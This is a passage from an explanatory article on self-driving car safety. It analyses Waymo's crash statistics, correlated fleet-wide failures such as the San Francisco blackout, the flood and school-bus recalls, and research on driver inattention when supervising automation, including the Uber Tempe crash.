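San Francisco also strongly influences the result, because it accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the expected serious crashes. Its share of expected crashes is so high because its benchmark rate is about four times that of Phoenix. Even if the Phoenix rate were applied to San Francisco, the overall reduction would be 91%.

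The objection about roads is more serious because reweighting can't resolve it. The comparison covers city and suburban streets, and Waymo says it does not yet have enough freeway miles to report them separately. Its cities also have hardly any snow. A fleet that moves onto freeways starts with almost no miles there, and a mistake at 65 mph does more harm than the same mistake at 25 mph. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night.

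Waymo also runs the analysis itself. It publishes the crash identifiers and mileage so that others can repeat the calculation, and Teoh and colleagues have done a largely independent analysis. They reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, then judged from the narratives which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By this count, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas. They were 91% less likely to run into the back of another vehicle and 40% less likely to be hit from behind.

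This supports Waymo's claim to be safer, but not the 95% figure, because the study covers crashes of all severities and ends in 2024. The judgments were subjective, and the mileage still came from Waymo. The institute is also not fully independent of Waymo, which quotes its research chief under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". But only a very large error would overturn the result for serious crashes. The reduction would still be 90% if Waymo had driven only half the miles it claims, and 78% if ten more serious crashes came to light.

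Software changes raise a different problem, since some of the miles were driven by versions no longer in use. Waymo pools all versions because smaller samples would give weaker results, and points out that recent miles make up most of the total. It drove more in the second quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. That quarter alone, with about 50 million miles and no known serious crash, would put the upper bound at 0.06 per million miles, still about 70% below the human rate of 0.21.

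At 4 million miles a week, a new version must drive for three and a half weeks without a serious crash to rule out a serious-crash rate as high as that of human drivers. Doing the same for deaths takes more than a year without one, and by then newer versions will probably have replaced it. A company that updates its software often may therefore never know the death rate of the version on the road.

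The hardest objection concerns situations the cars have not encountered. Phil Koopman has long argued, notably in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), that many rare surprises can together make up a large part of the risk, and that fixing each one after it happens hardly reduces the risk from the others. In the earlier example of a thousand weaknesses that together cause one death per 100 million miles, 271 million miles would have exposed only about three of them.

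A crash rate already includes surprises as long as future driving resembles past driving, because the cars meet them in traffic as often as they occur. But a record of 271 million miles without a death only puts an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles on the death rate, so weaknesses that have not yet killed anyone could still matter a great deal. Waymo also cites simulations based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it took the other role. These simulations are good evidence that the software would avoid fatal mistakes that people make, but much weaker evidence about mistakes that only software would make.

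### How much one fatal crash should change the estimate

Whether a fleet's first fatal crash should change anyone's opinion of the fleet depends mainly on how far its vehicles had driven.

A simple Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which is an estimate made before seeing the fleet's record. Suppose it is one death per 100 million miles, held as loosely as if it rested on a single death in that distance. Adding the fleet's own deaths and miles gives:

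estimated rate = (1 + deaths) / (100 million + miles)

The table shows estimated deaths per 100 million miles just before and just after a first death. The last column gives the estimate based only on that one death, without the prior.

| Miles driven | Deaths expected at the human rate | Estimate before | Estimate after | 95% interval from the record alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 0.8 to 186 |
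| 200 million | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.01 to 2.8 |
| 2 billion | 22 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.001 to 0.28 |

With this prior, the first death always doubles the estimate, but its significance depends on how many miles the fleet has driven. At 3 million miles, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have had only a 3% chance of a death, so one death is a serious warning, even though the true rate remains almost unknown. At 200 million miles, one death is fewer than the two expected at the human rate. At 2 billion miles, one death would be an excellent record, since even the top of the interval is about a quarter of the human rate.

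Prior beliefs about a fleet's safety matter most when it has driven few miles. After a first death, someone who trusted the company's testing enough to treat it as five deaths in 500 million miles would raise their estimate of the death rate by only 20%, while someone who feared a hidden defect should raise theirs far more. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a new fleet kills 0.2 people per 100 million miles and a 10% chance that it kills 5. After 3 million miles, the chance that it is the more dangerous kind is 9% if there have been no deaths and 71% if there has been one. After 200 million miles with one death, that chance is about one in 5,000, because a fleet that dangerous would be expected to have killed ten people.

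These calculations count every death equally, but when a car kills a pedestrian it should have seen, the death reveals a great deal about its software, whatever the fleet's mileage. Teoh and colleagues recall two crashes that ended whole programmes: an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. One crash was not enough to establish either fleet's crash rate, but it could expose a fault that the other cars were likely to share.

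## Failures shared by every vehicle in a fleet

A shared failure is a fault or missing ability present in every vehicle that runs the same software or depends on the same service. This breaks the assumption of independence used in the earlier Poisson calculations. Human drivers' errors are fairly close to independent. Fog or ice can affect many drivers at once, but a driver who misjudges a gap in Phoenix has no effect on the judgement of a driver in Atlanta.

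Robotaxis share maps as well as software, so a road closure missing from a map is missing for every car that uses it. A supplier may deliver a bad batch of sensors, and one mobile network may serve a whole city's fleet. The cars also call on the same remote assistance staff, so a request from one can delay the answer to another.

### Two fleets with the same average

In a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each with a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day, the expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.001, or one a day. If the vehicles fail independently, the chance that none fails that day is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. The variance, which is the average squared distance between the count and its mean, is then 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 1.

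Now suppose the only possible failure is a single shared fault, with a 0.001 chance each day of stopping all 1,000 vehicles. The expected number of stopped vehicles per day is still one, but the variance is 0.001 × 1,000² − 1², or 999, and the chance of any failure is 0.1%.

| On a given day | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | about 1 | 999 |
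| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
| Vehicles stopped when something fails | usually 1 or 2 | 1,000 |

Both fleets average 365 failures a year, so an average failure or crash rate does not distinguish them. An operator can handle one breakdown a day with a tow truck. The fleet with the shared fault runs without a failure for 2.7 years on average, and then every vehicle stops at once. It has a 69% chance of recording no failures in any given year.

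Real fleets fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two vehicles, from 0 (independent) to 1 (they always fail together), the variance for n vehicles that each fail with probability p is:

variance = np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice in two cars, but in a fleet of 1,000 it raises the variance from 1 to 11.

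Correlation also weakens the evidence from a clean record. A fleet of 1,000 cars accumulates 365,000 vehicle-days in a year, but only 365 trials of a fault that stops every car together. By the rule of three, a year without a fleet-wide stop cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a true rate of one every four months, no matter how many cars are in the fleet.

Some shared faults produce failures spread over weeks. If the software mishandles school buses, each car fails only when it meets one, but a bad release raises the failure rate of every car at once. Suppose the earlier fleet, with 2.08 expected deaths a year, has good software in nine years out of ten and bad software in the tenth. If one death is expected in a good year and 11.8 in a bad one, the long-run average is still 2.08. But the chance of at least one death in a year falls from 88% to 67%, and the variance in the yearly number of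 deaths rises from about 2 to nearly 13.

In April 2026, at least a hundred robotaxis run by Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). This is close to the case in the right-hand column of the table. Something similar had already happened more slowly in San Francisco.

### The San Francisco power cut

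On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends remote assistance staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so the system usually worked.

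Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the company noticed no particular trouble for some hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume. Answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections, blocking other traffic. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars. Waymo says the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

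The city's account is less favourable. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The trouble also began before 5 pm. The fire crew sent to the substation at 2:18 pm had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic. Later, another stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The hotline, also a shared service, became overloaded at the same time as remote assistance.

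Crash statistics would not include these stalled cars, because they have not hit anything. But a stall that delays an ambulance by 40 minutes is a severe failure, because the delay could easily kill a patient.

### Why the wait for an answer grew so fast

A fleet operator can staff remote assistance for average demand as long as requests arrive at scattered times. The county transportation authority reported that Waymo declined at a March hearing to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars (SFCTA, 2026), so the numbers in this example are invented.

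Suppose that 20 agents each take a minute on average to answer a request, and that 15 requests arrive in a normal minute. The standard formula for such a queue, Erlang C, gives an average wait of two seconds.

Then the traffic lights fail and requests double to 30 a minute. The agents still answer 20, so the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach an agent. If demand then drops back to normal, the backlog shrinks by only five cars a minute and takes another hour to clear.

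The city's records fit this pattern, since the largest number of reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. The real queue was more complicated than the example because a waiting car sends no further requests, which limits the backlog, but may block cars behind it that then need help themselves. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, pointed out that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, and speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. For instance, agents who answer requests in order of arrival may spend their time on cars that cannot move until someone frees the car at the front.

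Growth makes a fleet more vulnerable to such a surge. If requests are independent and average 15 a minute, the number typically varies by about 4 (26%). At an average of 1,500 a minute, it varies by about 39 (less than 3%). A large operator can therefore manage with a much smaller margin of spare staff on ordinary days, which leaves it with a proportionally larger shortage when a power cut doubles the requests.

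Waymo's changes since then mostly aim to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so cars there need fewer confirmations. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals also triggers an internal alert. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo product director Chinmay Jain told the hearing that the company analyses demand and can increase remote assistance to match. Reducing requests is probably the better protection, because an operator would otherwise have to keep staff ready for a peak that may come once in several years.

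Neither change would help if the mobile network failed along with the power, a possibility Smith raises. The outage reached some of Waymo's own facilities, and from about 3 pm the company was calling cars back for that reason. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations. The Cyprus Mail reported that she and Phil Koopman argue for extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size. San Francisco has asked regulators for emergency plans that scale with the fleet. The calculation above supports tying requirements to fleet size, because the risk of a surge depends on how many cars rely on the same people.

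### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The water swept it into a creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). If anyone had been aboard, they might have drowned.

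Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles because they shared a software defect that left them unable to stop for floods. In the United States, a software recall usually means a formal report and an update rather than a trip to a garage. This recall covers software versions going back to March 2022, so the vehicles may have had the defect for four years before floodwater carried one of them away.

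Waymo could not restore an older version because none handled floods properly. On the day of the accident, it restricted where and when the cars could drive, using weather controls and changes to their maps. The report describes this as an interim remedy, with the final one still in development.

The restrictions failed a month later. On 20 May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before any flash flood advisory had gone out, Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). Waymo said official alerts were only one of its inputs. But a protection that relies on forecasts can fail for every car in a city when the forecast is late.

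One of the paper's journalists, Rachael Knudsen, spent two and a half hours on a 20-minute trip. Her car first got stuck when it tried to pull over safely in a flooded church car park. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and later chose the deeper of two lanes under a bridge. Only one Waymo in the city needed recovery, and "a handful" of others were held up. Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities.

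### The school-bus fault, and whether the fix worked

The great advantage of a shared fault over a human weakness is that the operator can correct it in every car. When a person nearly hits a child and resolves to drive more carefully, other drivers learn nothing. Waymo's record with school buses is a good test of how much this advantage helps, because the company found the fault, wrote a fix and installed it across its fleet within weeks.

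All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its lights were still flashing.

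Waymo had installed the release widely by mid-September, and the first known violation came on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October. From 5 to 17 November, the company installed a hotfix (an urgent correction outside the normal schedule) in all 3,067 affected vehicles, faster than any regulator could retrain that many human drivers.

Even so, eight weeks passed between the first known violation and the end of the installation. The fleet was driving 2 million miles a week, so it covered about 16 million miles in that time, or 19 lifetimes of human driving. Given that mileage and its discussions with Waymo, NHTSA rated the likelihood of other earlier incidents as "high", according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

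The violations continued after the fix. The Austin school district reported a 20th citation by 1 December, two weeks after installation ended, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

Another violation, in Austin on 12 January 2026, had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, correctly, for a bus that was picking up pupils. It then prompted a remote assistance agent in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

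Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers in Austin are a poor model. The November fix dealt with a conflict inside the software, but in this case the car had stopped correctly. The weakness was that a single wrong answer from staff could override a correct stop. Every car that puts such questions to the same staff has that weakness, and correcting it takes changes to training and procedures as well as code.

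NHTSA announced on 9 November 2026 that it had opened a query into whether the recall had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

The fix may still have reduced the number of incidents per mile. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix. Almost a year had passed since then, and Waymo's weekly mileage had roughly doubled. Even leaving out school holidays, the cars drove perhaps four to eight times as far after the fix as before it. The rate per mile therefore fell a great deal if just over half of the incidents came after the fix, but it may not have fallen at all if nine in ten did.

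Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March. Before the fix, it had received 12 citations for this fault in about seven weeks. At that pace, it would have received more than 30 in the 20 or so school weeks between April and early November. Receiving none is therefore strong evidence of improvement, if police and school districts kept looking as hard as before. It is weaker evidence that violations have ended, because some violations, including the first one Waymo found, never lead to a citation.

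Judging by this record, an operator can deliver a correction to every car within days but may need months to develop one that works. The fault had also reached the cars through a software update.

### Releasing software in stages and suspending service

One precaution against a bad update is to install it in a few cars first, then in more if nothing goes wrong. If 5% of a 1,000-car fleet has the new version, a fault that stops every updated car will stop 50 cars rather than 1,000.

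A small trial is much less likely to find rare faults. The 12 school-bus citations came over roughly 14 million miles, or 0.84 per million. At the fleet's mileage then, a trial with 5% of the vehicles for four weeks would have covered 400,000 miles and had a 29% chance of producing at least one citation. The chance of seeing a violation would have been somewhat higher, since not every violation is cited. For a fault that kills someone every 10 million miles, the chance of a death during the trial would be 4%. Simulation and closed-course tests have to find most such faults, and they can find only the ones that somebody thought to test for. Releasing updates in stages also delays urgent corrections, as it did over the 12 days of the school-bus fix.

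Suspending service works faster, because the operator does not need to know the cause or have a remedy ready. Waymo has repeatedly suspended freeway service. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the recall report quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026). The company stopped freeway rides and recalled about 3,800 vehicles. By 29 June it had installed new software in every driverless car, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It resumed freeway driving in July.

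On 5 November three Waymos drove into a construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. If three cars each had an independent 1% chance of misreading a closure, all three would do so once in a million attempts. But when the cars run the same software and approach the same cones, all three may misread the closure almost as often as a single car would.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It did so despite Waymo's earlier corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company said that nobody had been hurt and no car had hit anything in the construction zones. Another recall followed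 within days.

Suspending a service can itself lead to injuries. If a week's suspension of the entire service moved 4 million miles to human drivers, Waymo's own figures imply about 12 more injury crashes. The true number would be lower, because nobody would replace the miles that robotaxis drive empty. Still, suspending the entire service over a fault that injures someone once a month would probably do more harm than good.

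Stopping only the driving that the fault affects, such as driving on freeways or in heavy rain, is far less disruptive because most trips can continue. In November 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo for an even narrower halt, only in its area and only while children were getting on and off buses. According to the district, Waymo refused. The company had finished installing its fix three days before the request and presumably thought the problem was solved, but it had very little evidence yet that the fix worked. Pausing rides for a few hours on school days until it had that evidence would have been a small sacrifice.

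## Why drivers stop paying attention when automation rarely fails

Robotaxis that share a software fault have no driver to catch it. Supervised cars share faults too, but their drivers may notice a mistake and correct it. This protection depends on drivers still watching after months in which the system has done nothing wrong.

### Four kinds of inattention

People use the word "inattention" for four different conditions. With vigilance loss, drivers get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them, even when they are trying. With distraction, their eyes, hands or thoughts are on another task, such as reading a message. Drowsiness makes them less alert, which slows their reactions and can end in sleep. Drivers can also be wide awake and looking at the road but not expect to have to act, and so fail to realise that the car is not going to stop.

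One condition can lead to another, since a driver who is bored with watching may pick up a phone or nod off. The conditions still need different remedies, because rest helps a sleepy driver but not one who is convinced that the car needs no supervision.

### Why it is hard to watch for something that hardly ever happens

The experimental study of vigilance began because Royal Air Force radar operators seemed to miss more signals the longer they were on watch. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published a laboratory version of their task. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps, one per second, and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps at once, which happened about 12 times in half an hour. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Shorter watches, breaks and feedback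 all helped.

Mackworth's figures do not transfer directly to driving. A car heading for a barrier is much easier to notice than a pointer jumping slightly too far. But his volunteers had a signal every two or three minutes, while a driver may wait months for a serious failure.

Rarity itself causes people to miss targets, even early in a session. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People who almost never find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target.

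Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, distinguishes between sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from its background, and the criterion, the amount of evidence a person requires before responding. A driver may see the car edge to the left as clearly as ever, but wait longer before deciding that it is a mistake. Waiting longer is sensible if nearly every odd movement is harmless, but it is dangerous when the car is making a mistake.

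Drivers also learn to trust a system by using it. Suppose a supervised system makes a mistake once every 10,000 miles that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, that is about 50 times the rate of reported crashes for human drivers. Someone who drives 1,000 miles a month with the system still has a 90% chance of seeing no such mistake in the first month and a 55% chance of seeing none in six months. By the rule of three, those 6,000 faultless miles only rule out a rate above one mistake per 2,000 miles, but few drivers will make that calculation.

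In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how the reliability of an automated system affects how well people monitor it. Volunteers in a simulated cockpit steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored the engine gauges. They missed far more of the computer's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between higher and lower. They monitored the gauges well when that was their only task. This suggests that much of the danger comes from having something else to do, which a driver with a phone always has.

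The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate a job because people are unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate. Operators who rarely do the job by hand lose the skill, yet they must step in when conditions are unusual and skill matters most. They must also check the work of a machine that was supposed to do the job better than they did. Car buyers generally get little or no training, although Bainbridge argued that the most successful automation, which seldom needs anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

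### How drivers change over a month

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have observed this on ordinary roads. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analyses video of 29 people around Boston who each used a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, Volvo's supervised system, as their own car for four weeks. The researchers recorded how often drivers handled a phone, used the car's controls, ate, groomed themselves or did something else that needed eyes and hands. They counted only driving above 25 mph on motorways and similar roads.

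Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before both updates, group B between them and group C after both. The table gives the share of driving time that each group spent on other tasks.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
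|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Drivers in groups A and B were at first less occupied with other tasks with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually. A study in Salt Lake City, *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior*, likewise found that people new to supervised automation initially paid more attention to their surroundings with it than without it. They may have been cautious because they did not yet trust it. By the second fortnight, all three Volvo groups spent more time on other tasks with Pilot Assist than without it.

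The size of the change is much less certain. Group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving, so it represents roughly nine minutes of activity, nearly all of it eating, grooming or handling objects. Group A's difference from manual driving in the second fortnight was not statistically significant, and neither was group C's. Drivers also chose when to switch the system on. If they did so on easy stretches of road, or when they wanted to eat, that choice would explain some of the difference.

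*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021) was an earlier analysis of group A. According to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020), Ian Reagan, one of the researchers, said that drivers who had got used to Pilot Assist were over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. In the 2024 analysis the odds were 17 times higher, but the 95% interval ran from 3 to 88. Even then, group A's hands were off the wheel only 6% of the time.

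Automated steering seems to matter here. In *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, IIHS reported that drivers using only adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance but not steering, were no more likely to let go of the wheel than when driving manually.

Group C's results are harder to interpret because its drivers were busy with other tasks from the start. They had the most capable lane centring, and their training had stressed the system's benefits, while the other groups heard more about its limits. They also drove more than twice as far as either of the other groups. The trial cannot separate the effects of these differences, but it does suggest that drivers can become inattentive within days.

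### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system, was driving itself round a mapped 11.2-mile loop. An employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash.

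| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up |
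| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the woman had been. It therefore kept treating her, as she walked across the road, as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane. Uber's engineers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators regularly encountered them.

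The software delayed braking for one second because Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard. The operator was supposed to handle real emergencies during that second, but nothing alerted her when it began. The software's designers had allowed hard braking only if it could prevent a collision, not if it could only reduce the impact, so the car still did not brake hard when the second ended, and it hit the woman at 39 mph.

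The operator's phone was streaming a television show. Video from inside the car shows that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road, and nothing had gone wrong. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and concluded that such a driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

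Uber had removed several safeguards that could have made up for an inattentive operator. It had switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Even with no response from the driver, Volvo's system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates somewhat how well the system would have worked.

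About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped sending a second employee in each car, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator had to record unusual events on a tablet as well as watch the road. Cameras filmed the operators. Supervisors rarely checked the video, but their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

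The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. It called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", meaning poor monitoring by someone who has come to rely on a machine. Marc Green disagrees in *Death By Uber 4*, arguing that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 routine runs of the loop and that the term "complacency" wrongly places the fault in the operator's mind.

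The kind of decline Mackworth measured cannot explain much of this, because the car had been on public roads for only 39 minutes. The operator was watching a show, although she knew Uber did not allow it. Still, Green has a good point that the company could have foreseen this. A company that has caught 18 operators using their phones cannot reasonably design a car whose emergency response depends on the operator looking up in time.

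### Avride's monitors

Eight years later, trained monitors were again sitting in cars that made basic mistakes. On 6 May 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Avride, a company with about 200 automated cars, some of which carry passengers in Dallas through Uber's app. The document that opened the inquiry, *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), covers 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. Agency staff watched videos of cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for traffic ahead and striking objects that partly blocked the lane. The crashes damaged property and allegedly caused one minor injury.

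Jones reports in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* that an operator was in the driver's seat during every Avride crash under investigation, but there was a recorded attempt to intervene in only one.

The crash reports don't establish that Avride's monitors failed 15 times out of 16, or that inattention was the cause. They leave out the crashes that monitors prevented. The same 16 crashes could have been reported whether monitors had caught 95% of the mistakes that would otherwise have caused crashes (304 of 320) or none. A report may also omit an attempt to brake, and a monitor has very little time to brake when the car swerves into the next lane. The Autopian's *This Autonomous Vehicle Firm Is Being Investigated for Crashes With Safety Drivers* raises the possibility of inattention but labels it speculation.

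Avride's mileage and its count of successful interventions would settle much of this. The company says it has already updated its fleet in response to the crashes, according to EVWire's *Avride faces NHTSA probe after 16 robotaxi crashes*. Better software should reduce mistakes, but it will also give the monitors less to do.

### What driver monitoring can and cannot measure

Carmakers monitor drivers through the steering wheel, a camera or both. A torque sensor measures the turning force on the wheel, while a capacitive sensor detects the touch of a hand. Neither sensor detects where the driver is looking. A camera facing the driver, usually with infrared light so that it works at night, tracks the head, eyes and eyelids. Software estimates whether the driver has looked away for too long or is falling asleep. If so, the car reminds the driver to pay attention, and most systems strengthen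 the reminder if the driver does not respond.

Cameras detect visual distraction and closed eyes well, but they are much worse at detecting vigilance loss, or a driver who sees a hazard and assumes the car will handle it. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding windows of opportunity* that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking, so a car can only infer engagement from behaviour.

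In a test-track experiment published by Trent Victor and colleagues in 2018, drivers supervised a car that performed almost faultlessly for half an hour and then failed to avoid an obstacle in its path. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 (28%) still crashed. They were looking at the obstacle when they crashed, so a gaze monitor would have classified them as attentive. Many had expected the car to avoid it.

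Mueller and colleagues studied how reminders affect drivers' behaviour over time. They gave a Tesla Model 3 for a month to each of 14 people who had never used supervised automation. The car used only the turning force on the wheel to infer whether the driver was holding it, because Tesla did not yet use the cabin camera to monitor Autopilot drivers. Reminders began with a flashing light and a message, then added sounds. If the driver still did not respond, the car slowed down and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

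Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 reminders, and 98% of these ended at the silent first stage. First-stage reminders rose by 26% between the first week and the fourth, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles. Over the same period, reminders that went beyond the first stage fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles.

The drivers learned to respond before the reminders became unpleasant, but this did not make them more attentive. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time they spent looking away from the road was 9 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first, and the share they spent with both hands off the wheel was 33 points higher. They took about as long as before to put a hand back on the wheel after a reminder began, and took their hands off about a second sooner after it ended.

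The sensor also triggered reminders for many drivers who were already doing what Tesla asked. In 52% of the first-stage episodes in which the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel. Drivers who are often reminded to do what they are already doing have little reason to treat the next reminder as a warning.

Mueller and colleagues are fairly optimistic that stricter rules could produce safer habits, because the drivers plainly adapted to the rules the car enforced. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group without reminders, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. In the Volvo trial, group C had more insistent reminders than the earlier groups and was the most distracted, but the groups also differed in training and mileage, so we can't tell whether the reminders contributed.

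None of these studies was large enough to measure crashes. Monitoring probably prevents some very long lapses, such as the 26.5-second one in Tempe. After that crash, Uber put a second employee back in the car and installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor within seconds of a lapse, but private owners have no supervisor.

### NHTSA's inquiries into Tesla

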